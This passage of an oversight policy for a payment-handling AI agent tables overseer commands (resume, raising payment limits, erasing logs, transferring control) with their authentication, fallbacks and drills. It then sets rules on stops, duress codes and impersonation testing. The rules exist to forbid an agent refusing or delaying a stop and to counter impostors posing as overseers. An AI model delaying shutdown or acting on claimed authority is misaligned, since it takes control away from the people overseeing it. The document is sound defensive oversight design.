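| Resume | Hardware key, or registered phone with a fingerprint or face match | 10 | Another overseer resumes it | After each stop drill | A restart takes over two minutes |
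| Raise the payment limit, to at most $50,000 for one hour | Two of hardware key, registered phone and named colleague, plus approval from an overseer at another site | 100 | Pause the task, call the registered number and alert the second overseer. If nobody confirms, the limit stays | Every overseer twice a year, with a key or phone missing | Four of 40 drills fail, or one impostor succeeds |
| Erase memory or logs | As for raising the limit | 100 | The agent stays stopped and keeps its data | Once a year, on a copy | A backup fails to restore |
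| Add an overseer or transfer control | Two existing overseers in person with their keys, then a wait until the next working day | 1,000 | A deputy keeps control | Once a year | An overseer leaves or loses a key |

These rules apply to every command:

1. The platform checks identity and enforces the limits. The model receives the result and must not infer authority from a name, a tone or signs of distress.
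2. The agent never refuses or delays a stop because the overseer seems drunk, frightened or coerced. It can object once it has stopped.
3. A duress code alerts the security desk and a second overseer, and restricts the session without changing what the screen shows. Only another overseer who has met the sender in person can lift the restriction.
4. For an hour after any emergency stop, payments and permanent deletions need approval from an overseer at another site.
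5. Each quarter, an authorised tester impersonates an overseer on every channel, always including a new private conversation. A real overseer gives the same orders for comparison.
6. The company reviews the whole policy after any real emergency, after any change of model, messaging app or credential, and whenever overseers use the fallback more than once in a month.
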